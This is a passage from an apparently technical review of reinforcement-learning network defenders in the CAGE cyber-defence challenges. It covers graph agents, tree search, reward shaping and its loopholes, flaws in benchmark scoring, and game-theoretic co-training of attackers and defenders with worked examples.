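The designer of a Challenge 4 team also has to decide what the agents' eight-bit messages mean. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025), the agents learn what to send so that they can warn one another of known or suspected threats.

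### Graph networks: using the links between machines

A standard neural network receives the state of the computer network as a fixed-length list of numbers, in which the first few always describe machine 1, the next few machine 2, and so on. The list doesn't show which machines can reach each other. If a machine joins the computer network, the list no longer fits the neural network's input.

A graph neural network treats the machines as points and their connections as links. Each layer replaces every machine's numbers with an average of its own and its neighbours' numbers, then transforms the result with learned weights. For example, if three machines form a chain, A–B–C, with an alarm value of 1 on A and 0 on the others, averaging alone gives B a value of 1/3 after one layer and leaves C at 0. After two layers C's value is 1/6, so it now reflects an alarm two links away.

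The same small neural network then scores each action on each machine, so the agent can handle an extra machine's actions without retraining. For actions on a connection, such as blocking traffic, it combines the entries for the machines at both ends. King and colleagues also gave the agent a summary of the whole computer network, because otherwise it could not weigh a problem in one part against a worse one far away.

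This flexibility did not help on the fixed network of Challenge 2, where the graph agent with the network summary scored a total of −60.14, worse than the −54.57 of CardiffUni's agent. The design did help in Challenge 4, where the network map changes. King and colleagues entered KEEP, a team of five graph agents that trained independently with PPO. The agent with the largest area to defend learned to analyse machines more often, while the other four concentrated on firewall rules. KEEP came fifth of 14, but this ranking does not measure how well graph agents cope with entirely unfamiliar layouts.

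### Tree search during training

A PPO agent reacts to its current observation without working through what might follow. Tree search does work through it, as chess programs do, but the search entry in Challenge 2 showed how slow that can be. In ACDZero, Li and colleagues confine the search to training. The agent learns a model that predicts the rewards its actions will bring, and before each move it plays out 16 imagined futures in that model. At each point in an imagined future, it picks the action with the highest value of:

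$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the action's average result so far, $P$ is the probability the actor gives it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the search favours actions it has seldom tried. Suppose $c$ is 1.25 and the search has tried restoring seven times and analysing twice. Restoring has an average result of 0.5 and a probability of 0.6, while analysing has 0.4 for both. The formula gives 0.78 for restoring and 0.90 for analysing, so the search tries analysing next. Analysing has the lower average, but two attempts are too few to judge it.

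After the search, training pushes the actor's probabilities towards the actions the search tried most often. The finished defender uses only the actor, so it responds as fast as any other trained network.

ACDZero scored −150.03 in Challenge 4, compared with −193.68 for a graph agent without search. Li and colleagues call this a 29.2% improvement, but the gain is 22.5% of the points the simpler agent lost. The evidence that search caused the gain is also weaker than it appears. As Rice and colleagues point out, the simpler agent's score matches KEEP's leaderboard score to the last digit, and the row for ACDZero with search switched off repeats the same average and spread, so it is unclear whether Li and colleagues measured that version separately. Training ACDZero took 2.5 times as much computation per step, but about 30,000 episodes instead of 40,000.

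### Language models as defenders

A language model needs no training in the game. It can read a description of the alarms, write its next action and explain its choice. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* tests such models as blue agents in Challenge 4 and introduces a message format that lets them work in a team with agents trained with reinforcement learning.

According to Rice and colleagues, the test compared language models with a retrained version of KEEP over two episodes against five attackers. Two episodes are too few to rank them precisely, because KEEP's score varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 49 to 83 points. The average of two episodes therefore has a standard error of roughly 35 to 59 points. The test dates from May 2025, so it does not cover the stronger models released since.

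A separate contest, the AICA Challenge, required agents to finish at least three scenarios, use machine learning for their decisions and score about as well as the organisers' simple rule-based agent. Only one team qualified, according to the AICA Challenge's *Results* page. Its agent used language models to make decisions and scored about as well as the rule-based agent, but it reused that agent's code for mapping the network.

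### The scores in CAGE Challenge 4

Challenge 4 closed on 10 May 2024, according to TTCP. King and colleagues describe KEEP as the best entry that did not rely on heuristics (hand-written rules). By that account, all four entries above it relied on rules of some kind. Those teams released no code, so outsiders cannot check exactly how their defenders worked. The table combines the contest results with later scores.

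| Defender | Design | Score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2024 | Heuristic | −113.81 | None on the leaderboard |
| Runner-up, 2024 | Heuristic | −118.46 | None on the leaderboard |
| H-MARL Expert, 2024 | Hierarchy with a fixed selector | −129.53 | Rice and colleagues measured −131.34 (−140.61 to −122.08) |
| HC-MARL, 2026 | Two-level hierarchy | −131.6 | Ten test runs, with seven defenders instead of five |
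| ACDZero, 2026 | Graph network trained with tree search | −150.03 | Standard deviation of 19.85 between episodes |
| KEEP, 2024 | Graph network | −193.68 | Rice and colleagues measured −191.34 (−202.61 to −180.07) |
| PPO | Fixed list of numbers | −597.28 | Standard deviation of 41.98 between episodes |
| DQN | Fixed list of numbers | −606.20 | Standard deviation of 43.22 between episodes |

The last two scores come from Li and colleagues. Not all the scores in the table are strictly comparable, but H-MARL Expert's lead over KEEP is well established in this game, since the ranges that Rice and colleagues measured do not overlap. Most of the lead comes from restoring fewer machines. KEEP restores about 77 per episode and H-MARL Expert about 40 fewer, and each restore loses the defender one point, so this explains about 40 of the 51 points between them. The order of the top two entries is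 much less certain, because they are less than five points apart and the measured ranges for the other two defenders are about 20 points wide.

Neither of the new defenders from 2026 beats H-MARL Expert, and no learned defender in the table beats the two best heuristic entries. Outside the contest, *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024), a summary of six British defence research projects, reports that learned defenders outperformed rule-based ones written by human experts, and that teams of agents outperformed single agents. One possible reason rules fared better in the contest is that entrants tune them to win, while a research project may need them only as a baseline.

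### Is the algorithm the bottleneck?

Hicks and colleagues argue that formulating the problem is a bigger obstacle in this field than algorithms such as PPO and DQN. Formulating the problem includes choosing what the agent observes, which actions it has and what earns a reward. They do not test this opinion, but the published scores allow a rough check.

The comparison by Li and colleagues supports them strongly. With the same fixed list of numbers as input, PPO and DQN finished 9 points apart, while PPO with a graph as input scored about 400 points higher than PPO with the list. Different teams trained those two PPO agents, but that can hardly explain the gap, since the worst of three long retraining runs of KEEP by Rice and colleagues still scored about −317. Using the graph also meant using a different kind of neural network, so the gain is not purely due to formulation. HC-MARL's action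 mask, which raised the score by 242 points, is a cleaner case. Foley and colleagues improved their B-line specialist's best training score from −13.5 to −12.2 by adding a single bit to its observations, indicating whether its last action had worked.

However, some evidence suggests that the learning method matters. In Challenge 2, the two scored entries that used other algorithms generally did worse than those with PPO, although two entries from different teams are a weak basis for comparison. If ACDZero's 44-point gain does come from tree search, then a better learning method raised the score without any change to the game. The heuristic entries also show that better play is possible in Challenge 4 than any learned defender in the table has achieved.

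Training is also unreliable. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times, changing only the random starting conditions, and the agents scored −190, −219 and −317. The 127-point spread is more than twice the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert, so a team that trains a new design only once cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better design or from luck.

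## Do the reward and the score measure security?

The scores in the CAGE challenges are sums of rewards, so a defender's rank depends on the values the game's designers assign to different outcomes. A defender should keep intruders out and keep the network usable, and these aims conflict whenever evicting an intruder takes a machine away from its user. The designers have to combine both aims into one number before training starts. Hicks and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. An average reward measures how well a defender has learned to earn reward, so a separate check is needed to tell whether the network is any safer.

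### How penalties set exchange rates

In CAGE Challenge 2, the defender loses 1 point for each restore and 0.1 points for each step that an intruder has root access to a user machine. A restore therefore loses as many points as leaving the intruder on the machine for ten steps, so in the last ten steps of an episode the defender gains nothing by evicting the intruder, as long as the intruder cannot spread from there.

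Restoring the operational server loses the same 1 point as restoring an office computer, although the factory depends on the server. Hicks and colleagues use this kind of pair as an example of actions that designers can accidentally treat as equivalent. Yawning Titan's own reward subtracts 10 points for isolating a machine, 8 for adding a decoy machine and 1 for restoring a machine, and gives half a point for doing nothing. Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for these values and call them arbitrary.

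With the wrong rewards and penalties, a useless policy can score well. In *SoK*, a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for security, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) give the example of a defender that locks every account, which keeps out attackers but also all legitimate users. They found at least minor errors in how 23 of the 66 papers turned the security task into a learning problem.

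An alternative is to reward each aim separately. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024), O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues gave a defender two rewards in an enlarged version of the Challenge 2 network. One was the usual security score, and the other counted the services that a simulated user could reach on a randomly chosen machine. They trained a series of policies, moving the weight from security to user access in steps of 0.1. As the weight on user access rose from 0.3 to 0.6, users gained considerably more access and intrusions increased only slightly. Above 0.6, intrusions increased sharply and users gained little extra access.

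A designer who fixes one weighting in advance never sees this bend. The Pareto front is the set of policies that can't be improved on one aim without giving up some of the other, and the owner of the defended network can choose from it after training. O'Driscoll and colleagues also trained a single neural network that takes the desired result for each aim as an input, so the owner can change the balance without retraining. It took 48 hours to train, compared with about four hours for each fixed weighting. With either method, somebody still has to decide how much downtime a given amount of security is worth.

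### When extra reward is harmless

Designers often reward intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping, because a defender may take a long time to discover the final goal by accident. Shaping can also teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theory of shaping, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

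A network defender could fail in the same way. Suppose it earns 1 point for each eviction and loses no points when an intruder breaks in. It then earns more by repeatedly letting in and evicting the same intruder than by using a decoy to keep the intruder out.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has this form:

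$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. In the eviction example, $\Phi$ could be minus the number of compromised machines. With $\gamma = 1$, a break-in then earns −1 and an eviction earns +1, so a full cycle earns zero.

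The reason becomes clear when the extra rewards are added up over $T$ steps. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state is the same whatever the defender does. If the game runs indefinitely, $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, the term for the final state shrinks to zero. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount. In an episode of fixed length the final term remains, so the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end. Klassen's slides prove this using action values. The value of every action in state $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best.

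Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe. Any other change may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the problem. For example, the penalty for a restore depends on the action and generally cannot be written as a difference between two potentials. It changes which policy is best, which is right only if the penalty matches the harm a restore does to users. Bates and colleagues add that nobody has established whether a suitable potential can be built for a defender that sees only part of the network.

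### Five reward functions compared

Bates and colleagues tested whether a defender learns better with fewer prices. They compared five reward functions, listed here with descriptive names.

| Reward | In Yawning Titan | In MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean network | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Lost network | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
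| Clean or lost | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Per machine | −1 for each compromised machine | Not tested |
| Detailed | −1 for each compromised machine, plus penalties for actions | The standard Challenge 2 reward |

Total reward cannot rank these defenders because each reward has its own scale. It also leaves out some intrusions. If the attacker takes a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward at the end of the step is the same as if nothing had happened. Bates and colleagues therefore count compromised machines twice in each step, once between the two sides' moves and once at the end, and keep the larger number:

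$$\text{Score}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\ m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

If three machines are compromised midway through the step and two at the end, the score is 3. Lower scores are better. The calculation needs the simulator's record of the true state, so it cannot be used on a working network.

They trained 25 defenders from scratch for each combination of reward and game settings, then ran each one for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. In Yawning Titan the network was a chain of 2 to 50 machines, and the attacker moved first, second or in random order. In MiniCAGE the attacker was B-line. The table shows the results for defenders trained with PPO. The Yawning Titan figures are averages over all network sizes and orders of play.

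| Reward | Yawning Titan: machines compromised | MiniCAGE: machines compromised | MiniCAGE: worst 5% of episodes | MiniCAGE: disruptions of the critical server per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Lost network | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |
| Clean or lost | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Per machine | 6.29 | – | – | – |
| Detailed | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

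In Yawning Titan, defenders trained with either of the two simple rewards for a clean network did far better overall than those trained with the detailed reward. The advantage came from the larger networks. With 50 machines, defenders trained with the clean-or-lost reward left an average of 6.58 machines compromised, compared with 16.06 for the detailed reward. With two machines, the detailed reward did slightly better, with an average of 0.85 compared with 0.92. The simple rewards had a similar overall advantage when defenders were trained with DQN.

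A reward for a clean network works well here because every episode starts with one, so the defender earns points from the first step and stops earning them as soon as a machine is compromised. With the lost-network reward, the defender has less and less to learn from as it improves, because the bad outcome becomes rarer. Whether the rewards are positive or negative matters little. When Bates and colleagues replaced the rewards of 1 and 0 with 0 and −1 in a ten-machine network, the defenders did about as well.

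Even defenders trained with the best reward, the clean-or-lost reward, had an average of 18 machines compromised on the 50-machine network when the order of moves was random.

The score also leaves out the "usable" part of "secure and usable". When the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan, defenders trained with the two clean-network rewards restored a machine on all 100 steps. They achieved the best possible score, 0.9, because the score does not count the disruption that restoring machines causes users. Defenders trained with the detailed reward restored machines on 81 steps.

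### The weaker result in MiniCAGE

The clean-network reward has almost no advantage in MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the two games. It left 1.29 machines compromised on average, compared with 1.41 for the detailed reward, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. In the worst 5% of episodes, the clean-network reward did worse, with 3.11 machines compromised compared with 2.02. The attacker also disrupted the critical server about nine times as often under the clean-network reward, although less than once per episode under either reward.

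The two groups of defenders protected different things. With the clean-network reward, the attacker rarely got beyond the user machines. Per episode, Bates and colleagues counted 0.33 cases of privileged access to the operational server and 1.31 to the enterprise servers, against 8.12 and 21.80 with the detailed reward. They consider confining the attacker to user machines closer to what a defender should want, since those machines have the fewest privileges. But the detailed reward subtracts 10 points for each disruption of the critical server, and defenders trained with it prevented such disruption almost completely. An organisation that would lose a day's production to one disruption might well prefer them. The hidden-compromise score cannot determine which group is better because it also reflects a choice about how to weight machines, counting a user machine as much as the critical server.

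The detailed reward may also not have had a fair test. Defenders trained with it made about 86 restores per episode. At the standard penalty of one point each, those restores alone lose more than seven times as many points as the best Challenge 2 entry lost in total against the same attacker. These defenders had evidently not learned to earn their own reward very well. Bates and colleagues did not tune the default PPO settings in the software library they used. McFadden and colleagues trained 20 defenders in MiniCAGE under each of four settings and found that changing a single setting drastically altered the final score.

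Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards give more effective defenders, lower risk and more reliable training. The evidence for this is strong in Yawning Titan, at least if users' lost time does not count. In MiniCAGE, the average improves only slightly and the risk is higher. Training runs there also varied more with the clean-network reward than with the detailed one (0.46 against 0.31 on the study's normalised measure). A simple reward therefore seems a sensible first choice when the network starts clean and its machines matter about equally, but a doubtful one when a single server matters most. Hicks and colleagues also recommend simple rewards, but this is not independent support because their paper cites this line of work and shares authors with it.

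### Rewards written by a language model

A language model might set the rewards when people find it hard to choose them. Mukherjee and colleagues described the Cyberwheel simulator to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, and asked it to make the defender more "proactive". The defender protected 15 machines, using only decoys. The table shows the immediate rewards, but some actions also brought smaller rewards or penalties on later steps.

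| Action | Human experts | Model, first version | Model, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a decoy | −20 | +20 | −5 |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The first version has the same flaw as the bicycle reward. It rewards the defender for placing decoys whether or not they delay anyone, and the defender can gain a net 10 points by placing a decoy and then removing it. The researchers asked for the second version so that decoys would carry a penalty again.

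They also had the model write rewards for a "stealthy" and an "aggressive" attacker, which changed how much the defender lost when the attacker succeeded. They then measured how long the defender held out before the attacker first did damage. These are the numbers of steps that it lasted in 95% of 50 test episodes:

| Attacker | Human experts | Model, first version | Model, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
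| Standard | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest switching between the experts' reward and the second version depending on the attacker. Their results do not support this advice well, because all three attackers followed the same script. They show that the attacker's mix of actions hardly changed, so a defender on a real network would have no stealthy or aggressive behaviour to recognise. The differences come from the reward tables and from chance. A 95% figure from 50 episodes depends on the two or three worst episodes. The experiment shows that a model can write a usable table of rewards and that its first attempt may need correcting.

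### What a CAGE 4 score contains

Researchers tend to treat a benchmark's total reward as a measure of how well an agent defends. Rice and colleagues checked whether that is justified for CAGE Challenge 4. They ran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders with published code and trained networks, and recorded every order and every action that the simulator carried out.

In Challenge 4, the simulator drops any order that reaches an agent still busy with its last action, but deducts a point anyway if the order was a restore. It reports no error and writes "sleep" in the log. The maintainers say they intended it to drop such orders. The published reward tables list no penalty for restores, and the documented observations do not include whether an agent is busy.

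KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem with extra code that checks whether an agent is busy. Rice and colleagues switched off that check in H-MARL Expert and replayed the same 100 episodes. The defender sent about 146 restores per episode to busy agents, and the simulator dropped them all. The actions the simulator carried out were the same as before, so the network was just as well defended, but the average score fell from −136.43 to −282.41. Without its check, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −286.90, which would put the two defenders 4.5 points apart instead of 51.

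The charge matters even for a defender that never gives an order to a busy agent. It makes up 41.4% of the points KEEP loses and 27.3% of those H-MARL Expert loses. The simulator's code describes it as a flat penalty for downtime, so it does represent real disruption to users. But it is the same for every machine and mission phase, whereas the other penalties in Challenge 4 vary with both.

The check also affects what a defender learns. Rice and colleagues trained four pairs of KEEP defenders from scratch, giving the check to one defender in each pair. The defenders without it scored higher in all four pairs after 100 rounds of training, but lower in all four from 200 rounds on, even when they had the check during testing. After 400 rounds, the average scores were −458 with the check and −708 without it. Rice and colleagues cannot say how much of this difference is due to the charge, because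 KEEP's check also changes which steps the defender learns from.

### Why a published average is a single draw

A defender picks each action at random according to its policy's probabilities. The official evaluation script fixes the random numbers that set up the network but not the ones that pick the defender's actions. Running the same defender twice on the same networks therefore gives two different scores.

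For KEEP, these random choices and the events that follow from them account for 88.9% of the variation between episodes, with a 95% interval from 71.6% to 99.8%. The layout of the network accounts for the rest. The standard deviation is about 63 points per episode, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points ($63/\sqrt{100}$). Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times over the same 100 networks and got averages up to 14.9 points apart, about three times the gap between the winner and runner-up of Challenge 4.

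A defender can also take its most probable action every time. KEEP then scores −552 instead of −187, and researchers often publish scores without stating which method they used.

### Why a supervisor looked harmful

Rice and colleagues discovered the dropped orders while studying supervision. They wrote a script that reads the true state of the network and orders a restore whenever it finds an intruder, then waits at least 32 steps before giving the same agent another order. Against the standard attacker, both defenders' average scores were lower with this supervisor than without it, even though it had perfect information.

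The script had been sending orders even when the agent was busy. The simulator dropped many of them and deducted a point for each. After a dropped restore order, the script still waited 32 steps as though the restore had happened, while the intruder stayed on the machine. Rice and colleagues changed the script to give orders only to idle agents. The table shows how much the supervisor changed each defender's average score over 100 episodes against the standard attacker, with 95% intervals in brackets.

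| Supervisor's orders | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Sent at any time | −12.8 (−27.1 to +1.3) | −24.3 (−33.5 to −14.3) |
| Held for idle agents | +12.5 (+0.1 to +25.7) | +3.3 (−6.2 to +13.8) |
| Sent at any time, leaving out the restore charge | +24.0 | +21.7 |
| Held for idle agents, leaving out the restore charge | +37.5 | +28.7 |

The supervisor's restores had been protecting the network, but the penalties outweighed the benefit. Holding the orders removed the apparent harm but did not clearly make the supervisor beneficial, since the gain for H-MARL Expert could be zero and the gain for KEEP is only just distinguishable from zero. Holding orders made a much larger difference against an attacker that concentrates on doing damage, at 173 points for KEEP and 316 for H-MARL Expert.

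A version of the script with no waiting period isolates the effect of the charge. It sent KEEP's agents about 402 orders per episode, of which about 74 took effect, and scored 333 points below KEEP's usual result. When the script sent orders only to idle agents, the simulator carried out the same actions as before in all 100 episodes, but the score was only 5.5 points below KEEP's. The 327-point difference came entirely from charges for restores that never happened.

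Anyone who tests a supervisor on this benchmark could make the same mistake, even if the supervisor is a person instead of the script. Rice and colleagues have not tested human supervisors.

### What researchers should report

These problems are easy to miss because many papers give too little detail. McFadden and colleagues found that 38 of the 66 papers they reviewed did not discuss how results varied between training runs. Only 19 showed that training had continued until the policy settled down. Just seven were about autonomous cyber defence, and the review left out systems with several cooperating agents, so these figures describe security research more broadly. The reviewers recommend at least five training runs for any result, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. They also ask for confidence intervals and a measure of the worst cases, such as the average over the worst 5% of episodes,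 which Bates and colleagues used.

The percentage of a defender's actions that are correct can mislead if "correct" is not defined. Li and colleagues reported that 61% of KEEP's recovery actions were correct, compared with 71% for their own defender, ACDZero, but did not define the term. Rice and colleagues tried two definitions on KEEP's restores. They found that 45.6% were correct if an intruder had to be on the machine just before the restore finished, and 71.6% if an earlier alert about the machine was enough. That 26-point difference is larger than the 10-point gap Li and colleagues reported between the two defenders.

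Rice and colleagues ask for five disclosures with every published score:

1. **The defender.** Authors should identify the exact trained network and version of the code, and state whether they used the released network or retrained it.
2. **Sampling and spread.** They should state how the policy picks its actions, which random seeds they used and how many episodes they ran. They should also explain whether the spread is between episodes, test runs or training runs.
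3. **Criterion and scenario.** They should define what they scored and on which version of the game.
4. **The attacker.** They should name it and limit their claims to it.
5. **Counting.** They should say whether they counted orders or completed actions, and give the number of restores of each kind.

None of the five published comparisons that Rice and colleagues examined, including the official Challenge 4 leaderboard, gives enough of this information to show that its scores are comparable. Authors could report most of it in one paragraph. Counting orders is harder, because the official script records only the actions the simulator carried out and doesn't save the reward for each step or the true state of the network.

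## What changes when attacker and defender train against each other?

In CAGE Challenges 2 and 4, only the defender learns, and it trains to beat an attacker whose rules the designers wrote. If the attacker also learns, the defender can no longer rely on one pattern of moves. Training then becomes less stable, and it is harder to tell when it has finished. Researchers have used game theory to address both problems.

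### What a scripted attacker teaches

In *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, Hammar and Stadler (2020) trained a defender against an attacker that followed fixed rules. The defender learned to predict where the attacker would strike next and strengthened its defences there. This works well against that attacker but could work badly against one that changes its strategy.

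The usual tests do not reveal this weakness. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025), for example, trains and tests defenders against the same two scripted attackers, Challenge 2's B-line and Meander. CardiffUni's winning entry in that challenge went wrong even when Meander only slowed down. Hammar and Stadler note in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) that most earlier work used static attackers, and that little is known about how the resulting defenders would perform against an attacker that adapts to them.

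### Two learners on a ten-machine network

In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, Kunz and colleagues let both the attacker and the defender learn on ToyCTF, the ten-machine capture-the-flag network that comes with CyberBattleSim. The defender could reload a machine from a clean image, block or allow a type of traffic, and stop or start a service. It always saw exactly which machines the attacker had infected, an advantage that real defenders lack. Its reward was the attacker's reward with the sign reversed. If less than 60% of the network was available, the defender lost 5,000 points and the episode ended.

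Both agents trained with PPO for 300,000 steps, in episodes of up to 2,000 steps. The trained attacker averaged only 6 points per episode, both against the defender and on a network with no defender, whereas an attacker that acted at random collected about 61 points in episodes that lasted only 140 steps. The trained attacker's low score was therefore not evidence that the defender had won.

The availability limit had caused this. Early in training, the defender kept shutting down too much of the network, which ended the episode and sent the attacker back to its starting point before it could learn how to spread. By the time the defender had learned to stay within the limit, it was also good enough to lock out an attacker that had learned little. Kunz and colleagues therefore kept the penalty for breaking the limit but let the episode continue. The attacker then scored 96.4 against the defender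 and 309.7 on an undefended network, close to the 320.2 of an attacker that had trained alone.

An attacker can also fail to learn because of its own reward. Kunz and colleagues trained one with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, and subtracted a point whenever it tried an impossible action. Most attempts to connect to another machine were impossible, so it stopped trying to connect and scored 0. Without the penalty, it scored 359. This matters in joint training because a defender learns little from an incompetent attacker.

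For the main comparison, an A2C attacker that had trained on an undefended network faced two defenders, neither of which had met it before.

| Defender | Attacker's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 320.6 | 286.5 to 354.7 |
| Trained separately | 127.1 | 75.0 to 179.2 |
| Trained jointly with an attacker | 98.5 | 75.9 to 121.1 |

Each defender cut the attacker's score by more than half. The extra benefit of joint training is much less certain. The two intervals overlap and are based on only about 25 test episodes. Kunz and colleagues also mention no repeated training runs, though results can vary widely between runs, as KEEP's did in Challenge 4. In addition, the separately trained defender had trained only against an attacker that acted at random. Training against a skilled attacker with a fixed policy might have helped it as much as joint training, and Kunz and colleagues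 recommend either.

The benefit to the attacker is even less clear. The paper gives two scores for the jointly trained attacker on an undefended network, 309.7 and 117.9, without explaining the difference. If the lower figure is right, joint training produced a far weaker attacker than solo training.

### Why two learners can go round in circles

Opponents that learn together face the same difficulty as teammates, because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. In an invented example, defence D1 concentrates on the servers and D2 on the office computers, while attack A1 targets the servers and A2 the office computers. The table gives the average number of machines, or hosts, that the defender loses.

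| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| **D1** | 2 | 6 |
| **D2** | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the defender starts with D1. The attacker learns to use A2 and takes six hosts. The defender switches to D2 and loses only one, so the attacker switches to A1 and takes five. The defender then goes back to D1. Each switch improved the score of the side that made it, so someone who tracked only the latest scores would see repeated success, but after four switches neither side is any better than at the start.

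In the 2020 study, Hammar and Stadler saw something similar on a network of four nodes, one of them the attacker's own computer. Each node has a strength from 0 to 9 against each of four types of attack. The attacker takes a node once the number of attacks of one type exceeds the node's strength against that type. Each attack that fails to take the node has a chance of exposing the attacker equal to one tenth of the node's detection level, so a level of 3 means a 30% chance. The attacker wins if it reaches the node that holds the data, and the defender wins if it detects the attacker first.

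They trained both sides together on three versions of this network, with five runs each. On the two versions with strong defences, the policies settled after about 1,000 rounds of training. On the third, where every node was weak, the attacker's success rate swung up and down by increasing amounts, even though the agents played some of their games against a pool of earlier opponents, a standard way to stop them from adapting too closely to the latest one.

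When both sides learned, the agents also settled on policies that chose at random among several actions, whereas agents trained against a fixed opponent learned to make nearly the same choice every time in a given situation. An adaptive attacker can work around a predictable defence, just as it can play A2 against a defender that always plays D1.

An agent can also become good against only one kind of opponent. Kunz and colleagues report that a defender trained against a PPO attacker did well against that attacker but poorly against an A2C attacker, though they give no figures. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for large games, describes a related problem from earlier research on programs that evolve in competition. A population can lose a trait that seems useless at one point and need it again later.

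### The double-oracle method, worked by hand

The double-oracle method keeps every policy it has found and trains each side against a mixture of opponents. Bighashdel and colleagues credit McMahan and colleagues with introducing it in 2003. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes it in three steps.

1. Take the policies found so far and compute a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of mixtures from which neither side can gain by changing its own mixture alone.
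2. Find each side's best response to the other side's mixture, searching among all possible policies.
3. Add any new best response to the pool and start again. If there is none, stop.

In the example, let the defender play D1 with probability $p$ and D2 otherwise. Its expected losses are:

$$\text{against A1: } 2p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 3p$$

$$\text{against A2: } 6p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 5p$$

The two are equal at $p = 1/2$, where the defender loses 3.5 hosts whichever attack it faces. At any other value of $p$, one of the attacks does more damage. At $p = 0.6$, for example, A2 would take 4 hosts. The defender's best choice is therefore an even mix. At equilibrium, the attacker plays A1 five-eighths of the time and A2 three-eighths, which makes D1 and D2 equally bad for the defender.

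Suppose the search in step 2 finds a new attack, A3, that takes 4 hosts from D1 and 5 from D2. Against the even mix it takes 4.5, which is more than 3.5, so A3 joins the pool. The expected loss to A3 is $4p + 5(1-p) = 5 - p$. The defender now chooses $p$ to minimise the largest of the three expected losses. This happens where $1 + 5p = 5 - p$, so $p = 2/3$ and the loss is about 4.33 hosts.

The defender now plays D1 two-thirds of the time. Against this mix A1 would take only 3 hosts, so the attacker drops it and plays A3 five-sixths of the time and A2 one-sixth. The discovery of A3 leaves the defender 0.83 hosts worse off. Changing the balance between D1 and D2 undoes only a little of the damage. To undo more, the defender needs a new defence, which it searches for in the next round.

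If the number of possible strategies is finite and every best response is exact, the method will reach an equilibrium of the full game, but in the worst case it has to add every strategy first. Bighashdel and colleagues also cite a proof that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in games where the players see only part of the state, as network defenders do.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the most that either side could gain by changing its strategy while the other side's stays fixed. Let $L(\sigma_D, \sigma_A)$ be the defender's expected loss, which is also the attacker's gain, when the two sides play the mixtures $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_A$. Then:

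$$\varepsilon = \max\Big\{\max_a L(\sigma_D, a) - L(\sigma_D, \sigma_A),\ \ L(\sigma_D, \sigma_A) - \min_d L(d, \sigma_A)\Big\}$$

The first term is the attacker's possible gain and the second is the defender's possible saving. Both are zero at an equilibrium. Before A3 joined the pool, the attacker could have gained 4.5 − 3.5 = 1 host by switching to it. The first equilibrium's exploitability was therefore 1 in the full game, although it was 0 in the game with only A1 and A2.

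Published exploitability figures are not always comparable, because some researchers add the two gains together instead of taking the larger one. Suppose the defender always plays D1 while the attacker splits its attacks evenly between A1 and A2. The defender loses 4 hosts on average. The attacker could gain 2 by always using A2, and the defender could save 1 by switching to D2. The exploitability is 2 by the definition above and 3 if the gains are added.

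Measuring a defence's exploitability requires the attacker's best response to it, which nobody can compute for a large network. Researchers instead train an attacker and measure how much it gains against the defence. If the training fails to find the best attack, the measured exploitability is too low. A low figure may therefore mean either that the defence is strong or that the attacker needed more training.

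### Learned best responses

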